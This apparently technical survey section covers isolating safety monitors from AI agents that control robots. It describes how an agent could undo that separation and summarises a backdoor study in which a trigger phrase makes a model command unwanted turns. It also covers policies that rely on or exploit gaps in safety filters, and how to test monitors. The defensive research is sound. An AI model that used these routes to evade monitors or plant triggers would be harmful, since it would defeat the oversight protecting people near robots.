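The table compares ways to isolate a monitor from an agent that can run code. In each case, the monitor's checks are only as trustworthy as that isolation.

| Where the monitor runs | What it shares with the agent | What could undo the separation |
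|---|---|---|
| Same user account | Files, settings and running programs | There is no separation to undo |
| Different account, same computer | Operating system, processor and memory | Administrator rights for the agent, or a flaw in the operating system |
| Same computer, with the agent in a container | The core of the operating system, and any folders or devices the integrator shares | A flaw in that core, or a container with too many permissions |
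| Separate computer | A network link | Login details or update rights that also work from the agent's computer |
| Safety-rated hardware at the drives | Power, and sometimes sensors | Access to the hardware's configuration from the agent's computer |

Containers often isolate an agent less effectively on a robot than on an office server. The agent may need access to the cameras, the graphics processor and the local network, and each exception an integrator makes for them weakens the isolation.

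Sharing a processor with the agent can also delay the monitor without any tampering. If the agent starts a demanding program and the monitor has to wait half a second to run, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 cm before the monitor responds. A monitor on the same computer therefore needs reserved processor time, and the motors need a timeout in case the monitor still falls behind.

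Moving the monitor to another computer helps little if the agent can still publish to the sensor topics the monitor reads or install the monitor's updates. If a coding agent maintains the robot's software, someone else should install new versions of the monitor and its rules.

### Harm within permitted commands

Isolation protects the check from the policy, but the policy can cause harm without interfering with the check. Sometimes commands are dangerous because of their order, as when a gripper opens while the robot is driving. A monitor can prevent that only if someone anticipated the dangerous order.

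A harmful purpose is harder to detect. A home robot that moves a walking frame from the bedside to the hall is tidying up if the owner has gone out, but may leave them unable to get up safely if they are asleep in the bed. The commands can be identical in both cases, so a complete record of the motion would not distinguish them. A check would need to account for where the owner is and what they need. AuthGuard-R's comparison with a signed mission helps only if the mission is specific enough to exclude the harmful version.

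### A backdoor that sends valid commands

*From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) studies a model that misuses its ordinary output because of a backdoor, the kind of hidden trigger that PROTEA also considers. In the scenario, a robot builder downloads an add-on that adapts a language model to robot control, not knowing that the add-on's maker tampered with the training data. The attacker has no access to the robot's messages, its ROS 2 software or the user's instructions.

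The test system had three ROS 2 nodes. One received the user's instruction, and another passed it to the language model, which returned a structured command with a forward speed, a turning rate and a duration. The third node converted that command into a velocity message and published it to `/cmd_vel`. The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in a simple simulator and on a small robot car. When the instruction contained the trigger phrase, a compromised model was supposed to command a left turn, whatever the user had asked for.

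The attack succeeded in 83 percent of cases on average. On ordinary instructions, the compromised models still chose the right action more than 93 percent of the time, compared with nearly 100 percent before the tampering. Commands still took less than a second, so a short trial with ordinary instructions might reveal nothing unusual.

In another version, the backdoor changed an intermediate instruction that the model wrote in plain language, but the model usually still produced the command that the user had asked for. A check that reads only a model's intermediate text can therefore be wrong about the command that follows.

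Xie and Wei-Kocsis write that valid structured commands can pass without setting off security alarms in the middleware. This is expected when the sender is genuine, but they describe no middleware monitor in their test system, so their claim is an assessment rather than a measured result. They also don't report the number of trials or separate success rates for the simulator and the car.

A speed limit would not solve the problem, because it can't distinguish a left turn the user wanted from one the user didn't. The researchers instead added a second language model, which compared the proposed command with the user's instruction and blocked the command if the two disagreed. This reduced the attack's success rate to about 20 percent, with little effect on ordinary instructions.

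However, the second model increased the total response time to between 8 and 9 seconds. If a spoken "stop" had to wait for the same check, a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel at least 4 m before it began to stop, so stop requests need a faster route. Because the test robot had only four basic movements, ordinary code could probably have compared the instruction with the command much faster, but that would not work for free-form requests.

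### Policies that come to rely on a filter

A policy can also adapt to a check through ordinary training, without an attacker. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. Some developers keep a safety filter on during this training so that the robot causes less damage. The policy may then come to depend on the filter.

In the earlier example of a robot near an obstacle, the filter allowed at most 0.40 metres per second. Whether the policy requests 0.8 or 5 metres per second, the robot moves at 0.40 and earns the same reward, so the reward does not train the policy to request less. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this effect action aliasing.

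Two simulation studies measured how much policies rely on their filters. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) had a drone fly a figure of eight within limits on position, speed and tilt, with a maximum score of 250. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) had a simple robot cross 1,000 spaces with randomly arranged obstacles. Some of the policies lost reward during training when the filter corrected them.

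| Test and training method | Filter on | Same policy, filter off | Trained without a filter, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, small penalty for corrections | 214 | 31 | 222 |
| Drone, penalty ten times larger | 211 | 211 | 222 |
| Obstacles, no penalty | 98.8% success | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| Obstacles, with penalty | 99.0% success | 92.7% | 51.4% |

The scores measure only how well the drone followed the path, not whether it stayed within its limits. In the test with obstacles, the policy trained with a filter but no penalty did worse with the filter off than a policy that had never had a filter.

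In both studies, the penalty grew with the size of the correction, so a request for 5 metres per second would be penalised more than one for 0.8. This largely removed the drop in performance, but the drone still broke its limits when the filter was off. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had less success with a fixed penalty of 100 points for each blocked action in a computer game. With the protection off, the agent trained without it outperformed all those trained with it. A fixed penalty is the same for a nearly safe request as for a very unsafe one, which may explain part of the difference, but the tasks and training methods also differed.

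Some developers remove the filter after training. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a real Unitree G1 humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter, but they report no failure rate. *HULK* (2026) also removes the filter from its humanoid policy, and states that the policy doesn't inherit the filter's ideal guarantee.

Keeping the filter on after training has better theoretical support than removing it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that training with a perfect filter need not reduce the policy's final performance, provided that the same filter stays on afterwards. A perfect filter prevents every action that would make a future failure unavoidable and leaves all other actions unchanged.

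Adding a filter only after training works less well than training with it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained robot dogs to reach the far end of a field before an opponent. Adding a filter to finished policies raised the share of simulated games without a safety violation by up to 22 percentage points. But those policies kept proposing unsafe movements, so the filter often had to intervene, and their win rates hardly improved. Policies that had trained with the filter won 76.5 percent of games in the symmetric version, more than any other method. They still violated a safety limit in 10 percent of games.

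A policy that relies on a filter does little harm as long as the filter works. If the filter fails, the policy's raw commands may be worse than those of a policy trained without one, so the robot should stop safely if the filter crashes or finds no solution. Agarwal's filter for robot arms would be a poor match for such a policy because it passes on the original command when it finds no solution.

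### When the filter has a gap

A policy can also learn to exploit a mistake in the filter if that earns more reward. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation that can be read as an example. An object moved along a line and had to stay within a permitted zone, but the reward was highest outside it. One of the filters ignored the limit on how quickly the object could brake, so it could allow speeds at which the object could not stop in time.

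With a cautious setting, the policy trained through this filter stayed in the zone in 99.95 percent of runs that began from a recoverable state, and scored −241. With a looser setting, it left the zone in every such run and scored −187, better than the best safe controller's −219. Zhang and colleagues don't describe this as exploiting a gap. The scores show that leaving the zone was rewarded, but not whether training steered the policy towards the filter's weakness or whether the filter would have failed with most policies.

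The same study also has evidence that a learned filter can be hard to get around. The researchers' own filter kept the object in the zone in all of these runs. When they froze that filter and trained a new policy with it in place, the new policy stayed in the zone in 99.98 percent of runs.

The protection depended heavily on how much weight the filter's training gave to safety. At half the usual weight, 99.99 percent of runs were safe, but at a quarter of the usual weight, only 0.01 percent were. A filter that works well in tests may be close to a setting at which it almost always fails.

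Gaps are a particular risk in learned filters. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* points out that training a filter only on cautious behaviour gives it few examples of the actions it must judge during real work, such as dragging a bag along a table. Oh and colleagues compared two filters on simulated cars. One relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations during training. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the stop succeeded. It had no violations in either task, but it needed an accurate simulation and a vehicle that is safe once it has stopped.

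Testing the policy and the filter separately can also mislead. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) shows that when blocking a software agent's action changes what it proposes next, results from runs without the check need not predict its behaviour with the check. The robot policies in the studies above were also much smaller than a VLA, and each was trained for a narrow task. The four VLA filters described earlier left the VLA unchanged, so they provide no evidence about whether a VLA would adapt to a filter. No public test on a real robot appears to have measured whether a VLA trained with a filter learns to use the filter's gaps.

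### What the published defences leave uncovered

In their survey of attacks on AI-driven robots, Liu and colleagues collected 61 records of defences up to August 2026. The research focused mostly on checks on actions and on the running robot, and much less on middleware, long-term memory and trust between robots. They caution that the number of papers on a subject measures research interest, not danger.

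One published defence is least privilege, giving each program only the permissions its job requires. SROS2 applies it to topics, and PhyAgentOS applies it to the tools available in each session. It suits VLAs and agents with a short list of tools, because an installer can write down what they need. For a coding agent, one compromise is to let it write and test code in a simulator and have a person decide what to install on the robot. In every case, a program can still do harm within its permissions, and the backdoored models needed only permission to send movement commands.

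Another defence puts the check on separate hardware, such as the dedicated chip in *S3A* or a safety PLC. A coding agent then can't stop the check by changing software on its own computer, unless that computer can also reconfigure the hardware. The check would still allow the robot to move the walking frame, and a false reading from a shared sensor can still cause it to give the wrong result.

The strongest limits are the ones software can't change. A mechanical stop prevents a joint from turning too far, and a motor with suitable gearing can't drive the wheels above a certain speed. Like other physical limits, these don't prevent slow movements or harmful tasks, and they don't prevent every movement caused by gravity. A load can still fall from a weak gripper, and a robot with low-powered motors may still roll down a ramp.

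Like any fixed cap, gearing also slows the robot when there is no danger. A robot geared for at most 0.3 metres per second needs 100 seconds to cross a 30-metre hall, even when the hall is empty. At 1.5 metres per second it would take 20 seconds. An operator who wants the faster robot has to rely on a speed limit that changes with the situation, and therefore on the device that sets it.

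## Testing a monitored robot before relying on it

A check that refused every command would prevent every collision the robot could cause by moving, so a large drop in accidents is weak evidence that a check is fit for use. Liu and colleagues make this point in their August 2026 survey and ask researchers to report a defence's drawbacks as well as its benefits. The table includes measures of both.

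| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Harmful outcomes without the check minus harmful outcomes with it, under the same attacks or faults |
| Ordinary task success | Share of tasks completed without any attack or fault, with the check on and off |
| Added delay | Time from a command's arrival at the check to its release, including the slowest cases |
| Frequency of intervention | Share of commands that the check changes or blocks |
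| False stops | Interventions against safe commands, per operating hour |
| Recovery | Share of stops after which the robot finishes its task, and how long that takes |

False stops are the hardest to count, because someone has to decide whether each stopped command was safe. Testers can run the check in a mode that only records, then examine every command it would have stopped. If the robot carried out the command without harm, the stop would probably have been false, but the command could also have been a near miss.

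### Six false stops in a shift

Suppose a check examines 20 commands per second and wrongly stops the robot once in 100,000 checks. It makes

$$20 \times 3600 = 72{,}000$$

checks an hour, which gives 0.72 false stops an hour, or about six in an eight-hour shift. To keep false stops down to one in a 40-hour week, the check could make no more than one error in 2.9 million.

This calculation assumes that every error causes a separate stop, but real errors tend to cluster. Glare on a camera might cause ten wrong verdicts within half a second and only one stop. An installer should therefore count stops during normal work as well as calculating them from an error rate.

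If the same robot works 20 shifts a month and meets one real hazard in that time, its operators deal with about 115 false stops for each justified one. They have good reason to expect the next stop to be false too, and every stop delays their work. A contributor to Tushar's forum thread says the operator usually discovers the problem during a demonstration and disables the check, which then stays off in production. This is only one developer's account, but a check can be very easy to switch off. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* documents a program that slows or stops a robot when something enters a zone around it. A single service call turns the program off while the robot is running, which is useful when the robot has to dock. An installer should log each use of that service and include the hours when the check was off in any estimate of harm prevented.

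### When an alarm costs more than it saves

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many false alarms from a monitor are acceptable. They studied simulated VLAs with monitors meant to predict when a task will fail. After an alarm, the robot stops, someone resets the scene, and the robot tries again. They counted each reset as equivalent to ten typical successful attempts.

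With one VLA, a simple monitor caught 88 percent of failures, but on average only at step 133 of attempts that would have timed out at step 220. Stopping 87 steps early saved about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm added about 1.24, because the robot had to repeat a task it would have completed. About 14 percent of attempts failed, so the monitor would have saved at least as many resets as it wasted only if it raised false alarms in no more than 1 percent of successful attempts. The researchers had tuned it for 5 percent, and in new trials the rate was 7.25 percent. Another monitor tuned for 5 percent averaged 26.5 percent, so an installer can't rely on a monitor to keep to the rate it was tuned for. Even a detector that caught every failure at its very start would have needed a false alarm rate of no more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful attempts to avoid wasting more resets than it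 saved.

These figures apply to monitors used to save time. All 262 failures in the study were timeouts, and the calculation doesn't account for injuries. Where a missed failure could crush someone's hand, many more false alarms would be acceptable, although they might still lead operators to switch the monitor off.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, puts down anything it is holding and backs away before the VLA continues. For one VLA, 33 of 66 failed attempts contained a moment from which this recovery gave a reasonable chance of success, compared with 14 without it. For another VLA, the number was 25 of 55 with or without the recovery, and for deliberately weakened policies the recovery made results worse. A recovery test therefore has to use the policy and fallback that the robot itself uses.

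In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026), the longer a joint had been locked, the less often the VLA completed its task after the joint was released.

### What zero failures proves

If a check fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the rule of three: after $n$ trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence.

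In the ROSClaw experiment, 97 of the 400 adversarial prompts on the TurtleBot3 led to at least one refused request, and no forbidden command reached the robot. The rule gives

$$\frac{3}{97} \approx 3\%$$

as the upper limit on the failure rate per such prompt. This holds only for similar prompts, and only for requests that the check recognised as forbidden.

The limit also depends on what counts as a trial. The refusal rates that Cardenas and colleagues report add up to 249 refused requests, and counting each one as a trial would lower the limit to 1.2 percent. But these requests were not independent, because a model often repeats the same mistake within a prompt. Even the 97 prompts were repetitions of at most ten wordings. Sending the same request to fixed rules again adds no new information, so testing with different requests would give better evidence.

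The rule also shows why testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Performance level d requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours, so a test would need three million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year would need six years to reach that total. Engineers therefore calculate these rates from the design and its components, and use tests to find mistakes in that reasoning.

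### Causing faults on purpose

Testers cause faults deliberately, a method called fault injection, because waiting for them would take too long. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes a ROS 2 node that drops, delays or corrupts sensor messages on their way to other programs, and a script that kills chosen nodes. The researchers built these tools to test a debugging assistant, but they can also test a safety check. *Scenario Execution for Robotics* (2024) describes how to set the amount of noise or the share of missing laser readings from a test script, so a team can repeat a test after every software update.

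| Fault | How to cause it | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Lost messages | Drop some velocity commands, then all of them | The robot stops within the controller's timeout |
| Crashed monitor | Kill the monitor during direct driving, then during a navigation goal | The wheels stop, and another program cancels the goal |
| Stale sensor data | Stop the sensor's messages, then repeat an old one with new timestamps | The robot stops in both cases |
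| Late command | Hold back a driving command until after a stop | The controller discards it |

The test for lost commands should measure the total distance the robot travels after the last command, including during the half-second before ros2_control's default timeout takes effect, because the robot may hit something before it stops.

A crashed monitor is most dangerous after the robot has accepted a goal, because the robot keeps pursuing that goal until another program detects the crash and cancels it. Nav2's collision monitor sends a heartbeat, every quarter of a second by default, to make its crashes easier to detect. No one appears to have published a test of crashing a command monitor on a moving robot, so installers have to test this themselves.

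By default, Nav2's collision monitor stops the robot when sensor data have not arrived for two seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 3 m in that time. Setting the timeout to zero turns this protection off. The example configuration in the documentation sets the timeout to 0.2 seconds for the laser scanner but 5 seconds for the depth camera, long enough for the robot to travel 7.5 m at the same speed.

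A timeout can't detect a camera that keeps sending the same old image. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen and black images in simulation. When the wrist camera failed at the start, the VLA π0.5 completed 21 percent of tasks with black images and none with frozen ones. With black images, the arm disturbed other objects in 5 percent of episodes and pressed hard on something for several steps in none. With frozen images, those figures were 43 and 36 percent. Unplugging a camera therefore tests only the milder fault. *ActFovea* (2026) describes a safeguard that compares changes in the image with the robot's own movement and holds the robot still if old images keep repeating.

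A command that spent two seconds in a network queue looks new to a controller that only measures when messages arrive. The controller can reject it as late only if the message includes the time it was sent and the computers' clocks agree.

Testers also need to confirm that the intended fault occurred. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, tested a simulated arm controlled by a language model and requested sensor delays of up to 1.5 seconds. The simulator had stored only half a second of history, so the delay was half a second at every setting. Without measuring the actual delay, Joy might have concluded that the arm could tolerate 1.5 seconds. In another test, Joy corrupted the model's written plans. A format check stopped the damaged plans from reaching the arm, but the robot completed none of the 15 tasks. Testers need to measure safety and recovery separately because a robot can respond safely to a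 fault without recovering from it.

### Faults that are worse together

Testing faults one at a time can miss the most dangerous cases. Liu and Thapa Magar (*When Delay Meets Drift*, 2026) ran π0.5 on simulated table-top tasks with two problems, a slow computer and a camera turned away from its usual position. They counted it as a safety violation when the robot pushed another object more than 2 cm or pressed on something with more than 150 newtons. They measured each result from the same 200 starting situations.

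| Camera position | Violations without added delay | Violations with 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Turned by 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% |

The delay added 3.5 percentage points with the camera in its usual position and 37 points with the camera turned. Someone who tested the delay only with the camera in its usual position would have judged it almost harmless.

With 20 kinds of fault, there are 190 pairs, too many to test on a real robot. An installer can begin with pairs likely to occur together. For example, Liu and Thapa Magar point out that an overheating computer slows its graphics processor, which delays every command. A hot day with strong sunlight could therefore cause late commands and poor camera images at the same time.

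### Where published evidence is thin

An installer can use research results more easily for some parts of a robot than for others. Liu and colleagues classified 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences by the parts they concern. The table shows eight of their twelve categories, and a record can count in several rows.

| Part of the system | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
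| Actions, code and tools | 29 | 46 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Models and training data | 16 | 12 |
| Execution control | 5 | 18 |
| Middleware, networks and external services | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Memory and retrieved information | 2 | 2 |

Three quarters of the defences cover actions, code and tools, where most command checks belong. Only two cover middleware and networks, the category with the fewest defences relative to attacks. One checks the structure of commands passed between systems, and the other detects tampering with network traffic.

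The survey focuses on robots controlled by AI models, so it probably leaves out much general work on ROS 2 security. Still, a team that relies on SROS2 permissions or a relay will find few results from AI-driven robots to compare with its own, so it has to test those parts more thoroughly itself.

### From simulation to a real robot

Liu and colleagues recommend closed-loop tests, in which each action changes what the robot observes next. Replaying recorded commands through a check is not a closed-loop test. They also recommend reporting separately how often an attack changes the plan and how often it causes the intended physical result. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks change the plan and 10 cause the intended physical result. A good speed limit might reduce the 10 to 2 but still leave 40 changed plans, which could cause harm that a speed limit doesn't prevent.

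The proposed tests have three stages. Simulators come first because they allow thousands of repetitions. Next, testers check whether simulated disturbances still have an effect when they reach the robot through real sensors. Finally, a real robot runs the whole task at low speed and force, inside a safety cage, with soft targets and an independent emergency stop.

The later stages matter because simulators often idealise vision, motion, network delay and how a safety stop behaves. Delay is easy to miss because simulated time commonly stops while the AI model computes. Liu and Thapa Magar had to imitate it by giving the robot actions based on old images. Benchmarks such as SafeLIBERO are useful for comparing filters, but they can't show how far a particular robot slides when it brakes.

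Only some simulated results reappear on real robots. Suh and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl. Faults in the wrist camera were the most damaging, as in simulation, and the real arm failed every trial with them. Frozen images had consistently pushed the joints towards their limits in simulation, but they did not do so consistently on the real arm.

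Trials on real robots are also few. Suh and colleagues ran ten per condition. In the ten with normal images, the arm never dropped the block or touched anything it shouldn't, but the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 26 percent. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor on a physical robot caught 8 of 11 failures in one task and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. The true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to just over 50 percent.

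An installer learns more from a small number of real trials by taking a measurement in each one than by recording only a pass or a failure. For example, the installer can measure the stopping distance in twenty emergency stops, with the robot fully loaded and on the most slippery floor it will cross. If the longest distance is 1.2 m and the check allows for only 1.1 m, the setting is wrong, even if the robot hit nothing.
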